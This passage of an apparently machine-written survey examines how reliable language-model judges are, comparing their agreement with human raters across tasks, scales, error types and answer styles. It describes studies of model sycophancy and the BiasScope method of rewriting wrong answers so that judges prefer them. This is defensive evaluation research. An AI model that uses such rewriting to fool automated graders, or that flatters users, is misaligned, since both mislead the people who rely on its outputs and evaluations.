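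Recent judges disagree with one another on subtler questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three judges to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The judges compared 14,201 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and a second human preference dataset. When they were asked which answer in a pair was more validating, they agreed at kappas of 0.29 to 0.41. Each judge called 40% to 46% of the pairs a tie, and much of the disagreement was about which pairs were tied.

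The judges agreed with each other somewhat better, at 0.39 to 0.52, on whether a single answer inappropriately agreed with the user. The study's main judge flagged 42.1% of answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 30.6%. These figures compare the judges only with each other, but no set of human labels could match all three, so at least some of them would agree poorly with people.

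### Twenty sets of human ratings

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) collected 20 existing human-rated datasets, with more than 70,000 items, into JUDGE-BENCH, which is different from Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench. They gave 11 models the human raters' instructions, where available, and asked for an answer without an explanation.

The table shows some of GPT-4o's results, using Cohen's kappa for ratings in categories, such as yes or no, and Spearman's rank correlation for ratings on a scale. The last column estimates how well one human rater agrees with the raters' combined verdict.

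| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural pairs (instruction following) | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat (conversation) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Medical-safety | Kappa | 0.01 | – |
| DICES-990 (safety of conversations) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe generation | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Switchboard (telephone conversation) | Correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
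| NewsRoom (news summaries) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Topical Chat (conversation) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o did about as well as a human rater on the two sets of summaries, better on recipes and far worse on Topical Chat. Averaged over all the datasets, its kappa was 0.28 and its correlation 0.50. The human figures are probably a little high, because each rater's own answer seems to count toward the combined verdict, as in MT-Bench. That could make GPT-4o look slightly worse than a human rater when the two are equal, but it can't explain a gap as large as a kappa of 0.05 against 0.58.

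A judge's agreement with people also varied with the quality it was rating. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 agreed best with people on whether a sentence was acceptable and on how wordy a text was. Two open-weight Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. No model agreed well with people on how engaging a text was. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on one model to rate every quality. They also found that asking for reasoning, adding examples or rewording the prompt did not consistently help.

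All 11 models also agreed with people more often on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that models are biased toward machine-written text. The gap matters because developers mostly use judges to grade machine-written text, but some of it may come from differences between the tasks, since the two kinds of text came from different datasets.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) is more optimistic than these results support. It concludes from several earlier studies, including JUDGE-BENCH, that well-prompted judges reach or exceed the human agreement rate in subjective domains. But in JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues found that most models stayed well below that rate on most of the datasets that had a human figure. The 2026 paper also states that GPT-4 matches the human consensus on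 Chatbot Arena better than individual people do. However, Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between people only on MT-Bench. There, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more often than they agreed with each other, although people agreed with the majority more often than GPT-4 did, at least partly because their own votes counted toward it.

The models in JUDGE-BENCH date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better on datasets where the judges were wrong, but MT-Bench suggests they will gain little where people disagree with each other.

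### Writing, translation and medicine

Writing was one of the subjects on which GPT-4's verdicts depended most on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues showed it pairs of nearly equal answers in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same on 86% of the mathematics and coding comparisons, but on only 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. When it was inconsistent on the humanities, it nearly always favoured the first answer. Two versions of a travel blog post may differ only in matters of taste, which leaves the judge little besides position to decide by. Zheng and colleagues note that the more consistent verdicts on mathematics could still be wrong.

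Even on summaries, a more constrained kind of writing, a judge that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.59 on NewsRoom but 0.35 on SummEval, where the downloadable Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.54.

Translation judgments can be compared directly with professional standards, because experts rated the translations. On English-to-German translations submitted to the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual translation contest, GPT-4o's correlation with the ratings was 0.63, against 0.81 for a single rater. On the 2023 edition it was 0.22, and none of the five other models with reliable output exceeded 0.23. The Chinese-to-English figures fell just as sharply, from 0.54 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. This may be because the translations had improved by 2023 and differed less from each other, which makes them harder to rank. Without a human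 figure for 2023, it is unclear how much better an expert would have done.

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that, where people had rated items on a scale, every model agreed better with lay raters than with experts. They speculate that lay raters may go by surface features that models also notice, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. But the expert and lay ratings again come mostly from different datasets, so the gap may arise because translation is harder to judge than everyday conversation. On a smaller set of DICES conversations labelled by both groups, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd. This doesn't support a large effect of expertise, but it is weak evidence because GPT-4o's agreement with both groups was below chance.

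On the medical safety dataset, the six models with the most reliable output all had kappas between −0.03 and 0.01, so they agreed with the human judges about as often as chance would predict. Many models responded to the medical items with explanations when the prompt asked only for a rating, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable answer with a random choice, which pushes kappa toward zero however good the model's judgment is. The low kappas are therefore weaker evidence of poor medical judgment than they seem, but they do show that a judge can fail in a professional field by not giving a usable verdict.

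### The rating scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 for scoring one answer at a time. Twelve graduate students and six language-model judges rated the same 150 items on each scale, with 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Raters could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range.

The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls as the differences between raters grow relative to the real differences between items. Over all 150 items, the judges' and people's average scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale (0.85), followed by 0–100 (0.84) and 0–10 (0.81).

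The choice of benchmark mattered much more. The table gives results on the 0–5 scale. Its last two columns estimate how well two raters of the same kind agree, calculated from the reported reliability of the whole panel.

| Benchmark | Judges and people agree | Average gap, share of scale | One person with another | One judge with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.91 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
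| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.89 | 10% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.86 | 13% | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.58 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.57 | 16% | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.52 | 9% | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Judges agreed least with people on MT-Bench, yet their average scores were closer to people's there than on any other benchmark, about 0.4 points apart on a 5-point scale. People gave the MT-Bench answers similar scores, so even small errors by the judges were large compared with the real differences between answers. Low agreement on chat can therefore mean that the answers differed little. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the gap between judges' and people's scores was large. Li, Zhao and colleagues think that these answers are hard to score without a reference.

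Li, Zhao and colleagues report that people were highly reliable on every benchmark, but their figures describe the average of twelve people. Individual students agreed only moderately with each other when scoring MT-Bench answers. The last two columns show that judges agreed with each other even less, about half as well as people on MT-Bench and a third as well on SummEval. A lack of right answers doesn't explain this gap, because it should have scattered people's scores as much as the judges'.

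Changing the scale also changed how the same judge ranked MT-Bench answers. A judge's scores on the three scales agreed with each other at 0.95 on average on ToxiGen, but at only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where agreement was 0.48 for the smallest judge, Mistral 7B. The judges ran at temperature 1, so randomness probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale in general but advise testing each task separately. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, but they used only 25 items from each benchmark, so differences of a few hundredths are too small to decide which scale is better.

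Scores for single answers have other weaknesses. When *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, the ratings varied from run to run, and the two answers to a prompt often received the same score. The paper compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences instead of people's, so its evidence is weaker on accuracy than on consistency.

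### When several ratings are reasonable

People can also disagree with a judge without holding a different opinion. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a single rater would accept more than one rating as correct. For example, a comment may be offensive in one setting and harmless in another, and the rater doesn't know the setting. Or the instructions may ask whether the comment is "toxic" without defining the word.

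Most tests make raters choose a single rating even when more than one is reasonable. Suppose a person and a judge would each accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as a fair label for a comment. If the person picks "toxic" and the judge picks "not toxic", the test records a disagreement even though their assessments match.

Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If half the raters label a text "toxic", they may be split between two firm opinions, or they may all find both answers reasonable and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations unless the options and instructions cover uncertain cases. They suggest adding a "maybe" option with a rule for when to use it, or asking raters to mark every rating that could reasonably apply.

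In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by their agreement with single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by fuller ratings. An earlier version of the study, with eight models, included a set of comments rated for toxicity. Judged by agreement with single-choice ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When people could mark both answers as reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first. These are the most striking cases, and the average loss may be much smaller.

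The fuller ratings also let the person using the judge decide how to treat comments that reasonable readers could disagree about. A moderator of a children's forum may want to remove any comment that some reasonable reader would call toxic, while the host of a political debate may want to remove only those that nobody could defend. With single-choice ratings, each rater has already made that decision and may have made it differently from the others.

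### Is the judge wrong, or is the question open?

Low agreement can mean that the judge made mistakes or that the question has no settled answer. The best available clue to which is how much people agree with each other on the same items. On Topical Chat, human raters agreed fairly well with their combined verdict, at 0.58, while the six models scored between −0.03 and 0.05, so the judges missed whatever the raters were responding to. On the arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people barely agreed with each other, and a judge counted as wrong had often just agreed with a large minority.

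Human raters agreed poorly on the DICES conversations, at 0.27, so the safety of those conversations is largely a matter of opinion. But the judges must also have differed from people in a systematic way, because all six had a kappa below zero, and random disagreement would give a kappa of about zero. They may have used another idea of what is unsafe, or the researchers may have matched the judges' answers to the labels incorrectly.

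High agreement needs the same scrutiny. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that people and judges may agree because they share a bias. Li, Zhao and colleagues' raters were all graduate students, as were most of those in the MT-Bench study, and other readers may not share their preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers who built MT-Bench on 92% of pairs without ties, and with the outside labellers on 85%. That comparison rests on only 201 votes, but a judge may agree most with the people who wrote its instructions.

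Whenever a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues also showed them GPT-4's explanation and offered three replies. Labellers called GPT-4's judgment wrong in 25% of these cases, found it reasonable and wanted to change their own vote in 34%, and found it reasonable but kept their vote in 41%.

Labellers saw an argument only for GPT-4's side, and only when they had disagreed with it, so a persuasive explanation may have won over some who were right the first time. Even so, the labellers did not consider most of these disagreements clear errors by GPT-4. An agreement rate counts the 41% against the judge just as much as the 25%.

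## What explains the differences between categories?

A judge that is reliable on final answers can be unreliable on proofs, and one that spots refusals well can be poor at judging advice. Researchers have tested several possible reasons. A judge may recognise a right answer only if it can solve the problem itself or if the prompt contains the answer. Some errors may be harder to notice than others in any subject. Judges may also respond to style instead of content, and the scoring scale may suit some tasks better than others.

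The clearest effects come from outside information that settles the disputed point and from the kind of error in the wrong answer. A judge's ability to solve the problems itself explains much of the results in mathematics but not the results on code or instruction following. Style and length mislead weaker judges much more than stronger ones. The scoring scale changes judges' scores, but there is little evidence on whether it changes their accuracy.

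### Judging and solving

If a judge has to work out the answer before it can recognise it, its judging accuracy should rise and fall with its solving accuracy. To test this, Tan and colleagues had four of their judges attempt the 350 JudgeBench problems. Each table cell gives the percentage of problems the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly in both orders.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
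|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

The paper gives Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round, but only the scores as listed above are consistent with the number of problems in each category and the overall score.

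The overall figures are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model that guesses at a mathematics problem almost never solves it, while a judge that guesses afresh each time gets a quarter of the pairs right. Suppose a judge always chooses correctly when it can solve the problem and otherwise guesses. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems, so it should have judged 54.6 + 0.25 × 45.4, or about 66%, of the pairs correctly. It judged 56.6% correctly, and the other three judges also fell 8 to 11 points short of their estimates.

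Most of the shortfall is outside mathematics. In mathematics, no judge was more than about 6 points below the estimate, and Gemini was 11 points above it. In coding, all four judges were 21 to 47 points below it. The prompt told judges to write their own answer first, which probably helped more in mathematics, where a judge can compare its final answer with the two candidates' answers. Two correct programs may look completely different, so writing a working program doesn't tell the judge whether another program works. The judge has to trace the other program step by step, which may be why reasoning models did so much better on the coding pairs.

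GPT-4o's row is the least informative because the team chose problems on which GPT-4o was inconsistent, so its solving score was bound to be middling. The comparison also uses averages, so it doesn't show whether a judge fails on the same problems that it can't solve. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) examined more directly whether a model that struggles with a hard question also struggles to tell whether a given answer to it is right. Their results suggested that it does, for both school competition problems and logic puzzles, but they describe the evidence as not definitive.

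LiveBench also provides a counterexample. Fourteen of its 15 top models scored higher on instruction following than in any other category. GPT-4o, for example, scored 68.6% on instruction following and 48.2% on mathematics. Yet instruction following was the weakest category for all eight prompted judges in RewardBench 2. The benchmarks use different constraints and score them differently, but solving ability alone would not predict this reversal. A model can plan a text around a word limit as it writes, but a judge has to count the words afterwards.

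*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight downloadable models as judges on three sets of mathematics problems. Each judge saw two answers and had to say whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct. The team predicted each judge's accuracy from its own problem-solving score and those of the two models that wrote the answers. For the four larger judges, these scores explained 85% to 93% of the variation in accuracy.

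This is weaker evidence about the judge's own ability than it seems, because the team fitted a separate statistical model for each judge, so the judge's solving score could vary only between the three problem sets. The answer writers' ability probably accounts for much of the rest. The best judges recognised pairs of correct answers more than 95% of the time, and strong writers produce more of those pairs.

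Stephan and colleagues also compared two ways of using a model to improve answers. The model could choose between two candidate answers, or it could solve the problem itself and add a third answer for a majority vote. Choosing did not beat voting on average for any of the four larger models. For the two judges whose averages the paper gives, choosing improved on the better of the two candidate models by less than one percentage point. In mathematics, at least for these 2024 models, solving the problem again helped more than judging the existing answers.

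### Reference answers and other outside information

A judge that has the correct answer doesn't need to solve the problem, so its accuracy should be high in any subject that has such answers. The clearest evidence comes from giving the same judge the same solutions with and without a reference. When Mahdavi and colleagues did this with competition problems, Qwen3-30B was much more precise with the reference.

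References work just as well on factual questions. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), whose prompts were built around known correct answers, agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one answer, 99.3% of those with several answers and 100% of ambiguous ones. The annotator and the judge followed the same guidelines, which settled in advance many of the cases where two readers might disagree.

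Without grading guidelines, a judge that has a reference answer must still decide how closely a response has to match it. Thakur and colleagues told their annotators to mark "December" wrong if the reference was "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" unless the extra detail was false. A judge that accepted "December" might be applying a reasonable rule of its own, but its verdict would count as an error.

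A judge also can't use a reference to check claims the reference doesn't mention. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, instructs its judge to penalise only direct contradictions of the reference because, according to the prompt, the judge can't tell whether an additional claim is unsupported without the source documents. An answer that gives the right profit figure but invents two reasons for it could therefore pass.

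Supplying the source material isn't always enough. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested judges on financial questions, some of them vague. The judges saw the question alone, the question with the underlying data, or the question with the data and a dictionary explaining what the data meant. Of 44 answers that mislabelled a figure, Sol, the larger of the two judges, rejected 14 with the question alone, 17 with the data and all 44 with the dictionary as well. The 44 answers came from only 13 questions, but Sol did better on nine of those questions with the dictionary and worse on none.

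The data alone could make Sol less reliable. On vague questions, it passed 28 of 70 wrong answers with the data and only 4 without it. On precise questions, the data made almost no difference. The researchers looked for this effect only after seeing the results, and it depends on six questions, so it needs confirming. Sol plausibly treated an answer as correct because the number it quoted appeared in the data. The study also tried a simple check that every percentage in an answer appeared in the data, and that check passed 31 of 35 misleading answers.

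Outside information therefore helps most when it settles the point in dispute. In proof grading, a correct solution shows one valid proof, but the judge still has to decide whether a different proof works. That would explain why marking guides changed GPT-OSS-120B's precision by only a few points, in either direction. Access to references also doesn't explain why judges do well on some tasks without them, such as detecting refusals.

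### The kind of error in the wrong answer

Two wrong answers to the same question can be very different to judge. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues planted errors in answers to questions on medicine, law, science, logic, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a version with one of four errors:

- A fabrication adds a plausible detail that nothing supports, such as an invented statistic.
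- A logical reversal flips one relationship, such as cause and effect.
- An overclaim removes the qualifications from a statement and makes it absolute.
- An omission leaves out a condition that the answer needs, such as when a patient should not take a drug.

Most judges scored above 90% on most types of error in the full set of 2,092 pairs. To make a harder test, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro add a minor flaw to each correct answer and one or two true statements to each wrong one, which produced 139 usable pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both answer orders, so guessing scores 50%. The column for reversals and overclaims is calculated from the other figures.

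| Judge | All (139) | Fabrications (39) | Reversals and overclaims (70) | Omissions (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 90.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 76.9 | 82.1 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3 | 56.4 | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.3 | 79.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 26.9 | 64.3 | 51.7 |

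Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, got 91% of the reversals and overclaims right but only 37% of the omissions. Five of the seven judges scored below 50% on omissions, which suggests they tended to choose the incomplete answer. The way Li and colleagues built the pairs may explain this. The correct answer contained a small flaw that a careful reader could see, while the incomplete answer might contain nothing false. A judge that detects flaws but not omissions would choose the incomplete answer.

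Li and colleagues describe Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini as the two strongest judges on omissions, but their scores of 57% and 52% are about what guessing would give. The sample also had only 30 omissions, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from 23% to 52%. These results can't establish which judge handles omissions best, but none of the seven was clearly better than chance.

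Omissions were much easier to judge in the original pairs, where at least one judge was wrong on 39 of 523 omissions, 152 of 523 fabrications and 16 of 523 reversals. A missing condition stands out when the two answers are otherwise alike, because the other answer contains it. It is easier to overlook when the answers differ in several ways, as answers from two different models usually do. Judges make a similar mistake in mathematics when they accept incomplete proofs.

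Even checking a judge's explanation is harder when the error is an omission. Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess whether the judges' reasons identified the planted error. The model agreed with a human annotator on all 17 fabrications in the sample but on only 36 of the 42 omissions.

The full set spreads each type of error evenly across the six subjects, so differences between subjects can't explain differences between error types. The hard set is too small to show whether error type matters more than subject, because dividing its 139 pairs by both would leave about six in each group. Scores fell by up to 40 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the wrong answers instead of GPT-4o, although the errors had similar ratings for subtlety. The judges' ranking stayed much the same on most measures.

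### Style and length in place of quality

Stephan and colleagues suspected that their judges relied partly on style, so they trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from the text of the two answers. Some classifiers used the words, and others used only the sequence of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. These classifiers couldn't evaluate the mathematics, yet they correctly predicted 69% to 76% of the verdicts of the four larger judges. The team concludes that the judges' verdicts are largely independent of the reasoning in the answers.

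That conclusion is too strong. A classifier that always predicted a judge's most common verdict could also score well, and the judges probably called both answers correct much of the time, since they had most trouble recognising that both were wrong. The words also indicate a question's topic, its difficulty and which model probably answered it. All of these are related to correctness, so the words would partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

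The same study has more direct evidence of bias. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if the generally stronger model had written it, but was often below 20% if the weaker model had. Stephan and colleagues think that stronger models write more convincingly. Alternatively, the judge may make the same mistake as the stronger model, because a problem that a strong model gets wrong may contain a trap. The cause would then be the judge's limited ability to solve the problem, and the study can't separate this explanation from bias.

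This bias does little harm when a judge only has to rank models. All the larger judges chose the better model's answers more often in every comparison, partly because they favoured that model even when it was wrong.

The four judges date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. More recent tests by Li and colleagues suggest that style and length still influence some judges but not others. The researchers took 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. In one test they rewrote the pairs in a more formal style, and in another they doubled the length of the wrong answer. A judge passed only if it chose correctly both before and after the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84.7% of the time in both tests. Llama 3.3 70B passed 73.9% of the time when the style changed but only 32.2% when the wrong answer became longer. GPT-4o passed 36.7% of the time in the style test and 20.4% in the length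 test.

Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar contrast in proof grading, where their crude rule based on surface cues beat GPT-4.1 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. In LLMBar, too, the weaker judges were the ones misled by polished answers. Style explains much less about how judges perform on code, where removing comments barely changed their accuracy.

### The scoring scale

A judge that scores one answer at a time has to express its judgment as a number, which may be harder for some tasks than for others. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range of the scoring scale. GPT-5-mini answered questions from eight benchmarks and then graded its own answers on 13 scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and odd ranges such as 0.74 to 1.48. The team converted all the scores to a 0–100 range. The table shows the average percentage of scores that differed by more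 than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scores that moved | The study's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | 26.0% | Needs judgment |
| WildBench | Real user requests | 23.1% | Needs judgment |
| WritingBench | Writing | 20.7% | Needs judgment |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 14.6% | Checkable answer |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 13.4% | Checkable answer |
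| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 11.8% | Checkable answer |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat requests | 9.9% | Needs judgment |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 7.3% | Checkable answer |

Kim and colleagues report that 19.9% of scores changed on tasks that need judgment, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Part of this gap comes from grouping IFEval with the judgment tasks, although its instructions are checkable by design. Moving it to the other group would narrow the gap to 17.9% against 14.6%. IFEval scores may be unstable because an answer can follow some instructions and break others, which puts its score in the middle of the scale. An answer that is simply right or wrong usually gets the highest or lowest score.

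Arena-Hard scores were stable for a different reason. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave its own answers an average equivalent to 97.4 out of 100, so most scores were already at the top and had little room to vary. Stable scores on open-ended tasks therefore don't show that the judge can tell good answers from excellent ones.

The most unusual scales changed the most scores because the judge tended to give round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 is 80% of the way up that scale, so answers that would have received full marks on the 0–5 scale received the equivalent of 80 out of 100.

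Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On that scale, the instruction cut the share of scores that changed from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. It is clear what makes a mathematics answer fully correct, whereas nearly any chat reply could be better.

The study provides more evidence on consistency than on accuracy, which it measured only on GPQA and AIME. Accuracy here is the chance that a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, reached 0.875, not far below GPT-5.4 at 0.934. But 88% of Gemma's scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 scale and the 0.74–1.48 scale, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4. A judge can therefore rank answers fairly well even though its scores shift. The shift matters most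 when a developer uses a fixed pass mark.

### What the category label still predicts

Differences within one category can be as large as differences between categories. The table lists some examples from within categories. Its rows don't all use the same measure, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

| Task | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B | Primary-school problems, then competition problems | 90% to 61% accuracy |
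| Mathematics, Qwen3-30B | With a reference answer, then without one | 92% to 60% precision |
| Code, average of twelve judges | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% to 62% accuracy |
| Everyday chat, GPT-4o | Ordinary wrong answers, then misleading ones | 96% to 76% accuracy |
| Mixed questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reversals and overclaims, then omissions | 91% to 37% accuracy |

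Difficulty doesn't always lower accuracy as much as the first row suggests. The 90% and 61% come from Stephan and colleagues' full set of pairs, many of which contained two correct or two wrong answers. On pairs with exactly one correct answer, Llama scored 78% on the primary-school problems and 72% on the competition problems. Much of its drop from 90% to 61% probably came from pairs in which both answers were wrong, which are more common when problems are harder.

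The judge's task can also vary by criterion within a single answer. *FinLFQA* (2025) compared GPT-4o's scores for 50 long answers about finance with those of two annotators who had finance backgrounds. The correlation was 0.81 for both accuracy and numerical correctness, but 0.63 for whether the company reports supported the claims. The judge can check accuracy against a known answer, but it has to check the support claim by claim. With 50 examples, the difference could be partly due to chance.

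A category label is useful partly because it indicates other properties of the task. For example, mathematics questions usually have a short correct answer, while the ground truth for chat is usually someone's preference. Once a developer knows whether there is a reference answer, who set the ground-truth labels, how hard the questions are and what errors to expect, knowing the category should help less.

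JudgeBench gives some idea of how much the task category itself matters, because the same model wrote the answers in all four categories and the label sources and difficulty were broadly similar. The types of error may have differed, however. Scores still varied between categories, but which category was hardest depended on the judge.

Reasoning for longer helped o3-mini far more when judging reasoning and coding tasks than when judging knowledge tasks. A judge can find a bug or a broken deduction by working through the text, but longer reasoning is less likely to help if the judge lacks a fact it needs.

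## How far do the results carry over to new tasks, models and uses?

A developer who chooses a judge from published results will use it in conditions that the tests didn't cover. The answers may come from a different model, or users may write in another language. The developer may keep only the answers that the judge scores highest, or train a model to produce such answers. The judge itself may change when its provider updates it.

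The ranking of judges from best to worst stays fairly stable when the task, model or use changes, but their scores can change a lot. In one test, the average score of seven judges fell by 9 to 33 points, depending on the type of error, when a different model wrote the wrong answers. On a benchmark built to mislead judges, four of the same seven lost more than three quarters of their score.

### When another model writes the answers

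Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 20 points less accurate on the JudgeBench pairs it had written than on those written by GPT-4o. Claude's pairs include a larger share of knowledge questions (57% against 44%), but this explains little of the gap because Claude scored about the same in every category. GPT-4o was 3 points less accurate on Claude's pairs than on its own, and the different mix of questions could explain about 1 of those points.

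The way Tan and colleagues chose the questions probably explains much of Claude's drop. Claude's set contains only questions that it answered inconsistently, so the wrong answers were real mistakes of the kind Claude makes. A team that uses a model to judge that model's own answers faces the same problem.

Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of GPT-4o, plant the errors in the wrong answers to 200 of their questions. They kept the questions, correct answers and instructions the same. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost. The last column uses two-order accuracy, and the others average the two orders.

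| Judge | Fabrications | Reversals | Overclaims | Omissions | All errors, both orders right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37 | 24 | 26 | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 22 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 22 | 12 | 16 | 34 |

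Every judge lost accuracy on every type of error. Fabrications became much harder to detect, perhaps because Claude invented more believable details. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors about equally subtle, so a model's rating of an error's subtlety doesn't reliably predict how often judges will miss it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost fewer points than most other judges, although it had written these errors itself. The contrast with JudgeBench makes sense because Claude planted the errors on request, so it must have been able to recognize them. A judge's score on planted errors therefore may not show how well it detects models' unintentional mistakes.

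The order of the judges hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two sets was between 0.84 and 1.00 on every measure except omissions, where it was 0.25 because the judges' scores were too close together to rank. Li and colleagues also ranked the seven judges by two-order accuracy on six benchmarks. The correlations between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.87, and none was below 0.71. Norman and colleagues found larger changes in rank, but many of their 21 judges were already nearly equal.

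### When someone rewrites the wrong answers to mislead the judge

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, looked for features that make judges prefer a wrong answer. Their method works in rounds:

1. A language model rewrites the wrong answers in a benchmark so that they show a feature known to attract judges, such as greater length.
2. The judge chooses between the right answers and the rewritten ones, then explains the choices it got wrong.
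3. The first model reads these explanations and names other features that may have misled the judge.
4. The team tests each new feature on JudgeBench and keeps it if it raises the judge's error rate.

A judge may treat unusual information as more important than it is, and may prefer wording that exactly matches a source to an equally correct paraphrase.

The team then used ten features to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They rewrote the wrong answer in each of 620 JudgeBench pairs in ten ways, which gave 6,200 pairs. They kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both answer orders. People then removed 163 pairs whose two answers reached the same result, which left 1,178. The rewritten answers were only 8.4% longer than the originals.

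Four of the five strong models that Lai and colleagues tested did no better than guessing. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, so the rewriting must have made it more likely to choose wrong answers. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 was wrong only 20.4% of the time. On average, the five models' error rates were 25.9 percentage points higher than on JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues ran their seven judges on both benchmarks. The first two columns of scores give two-order accuracy, with the second calculated from the reported drops. The last column gives the average of the drops in knowledge accuracy, reasoning accuracy and two-order accuracy.

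| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Share of score kept | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% | 82% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% | 77% | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% | 51% | 30.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% | 23% | 47.0 |
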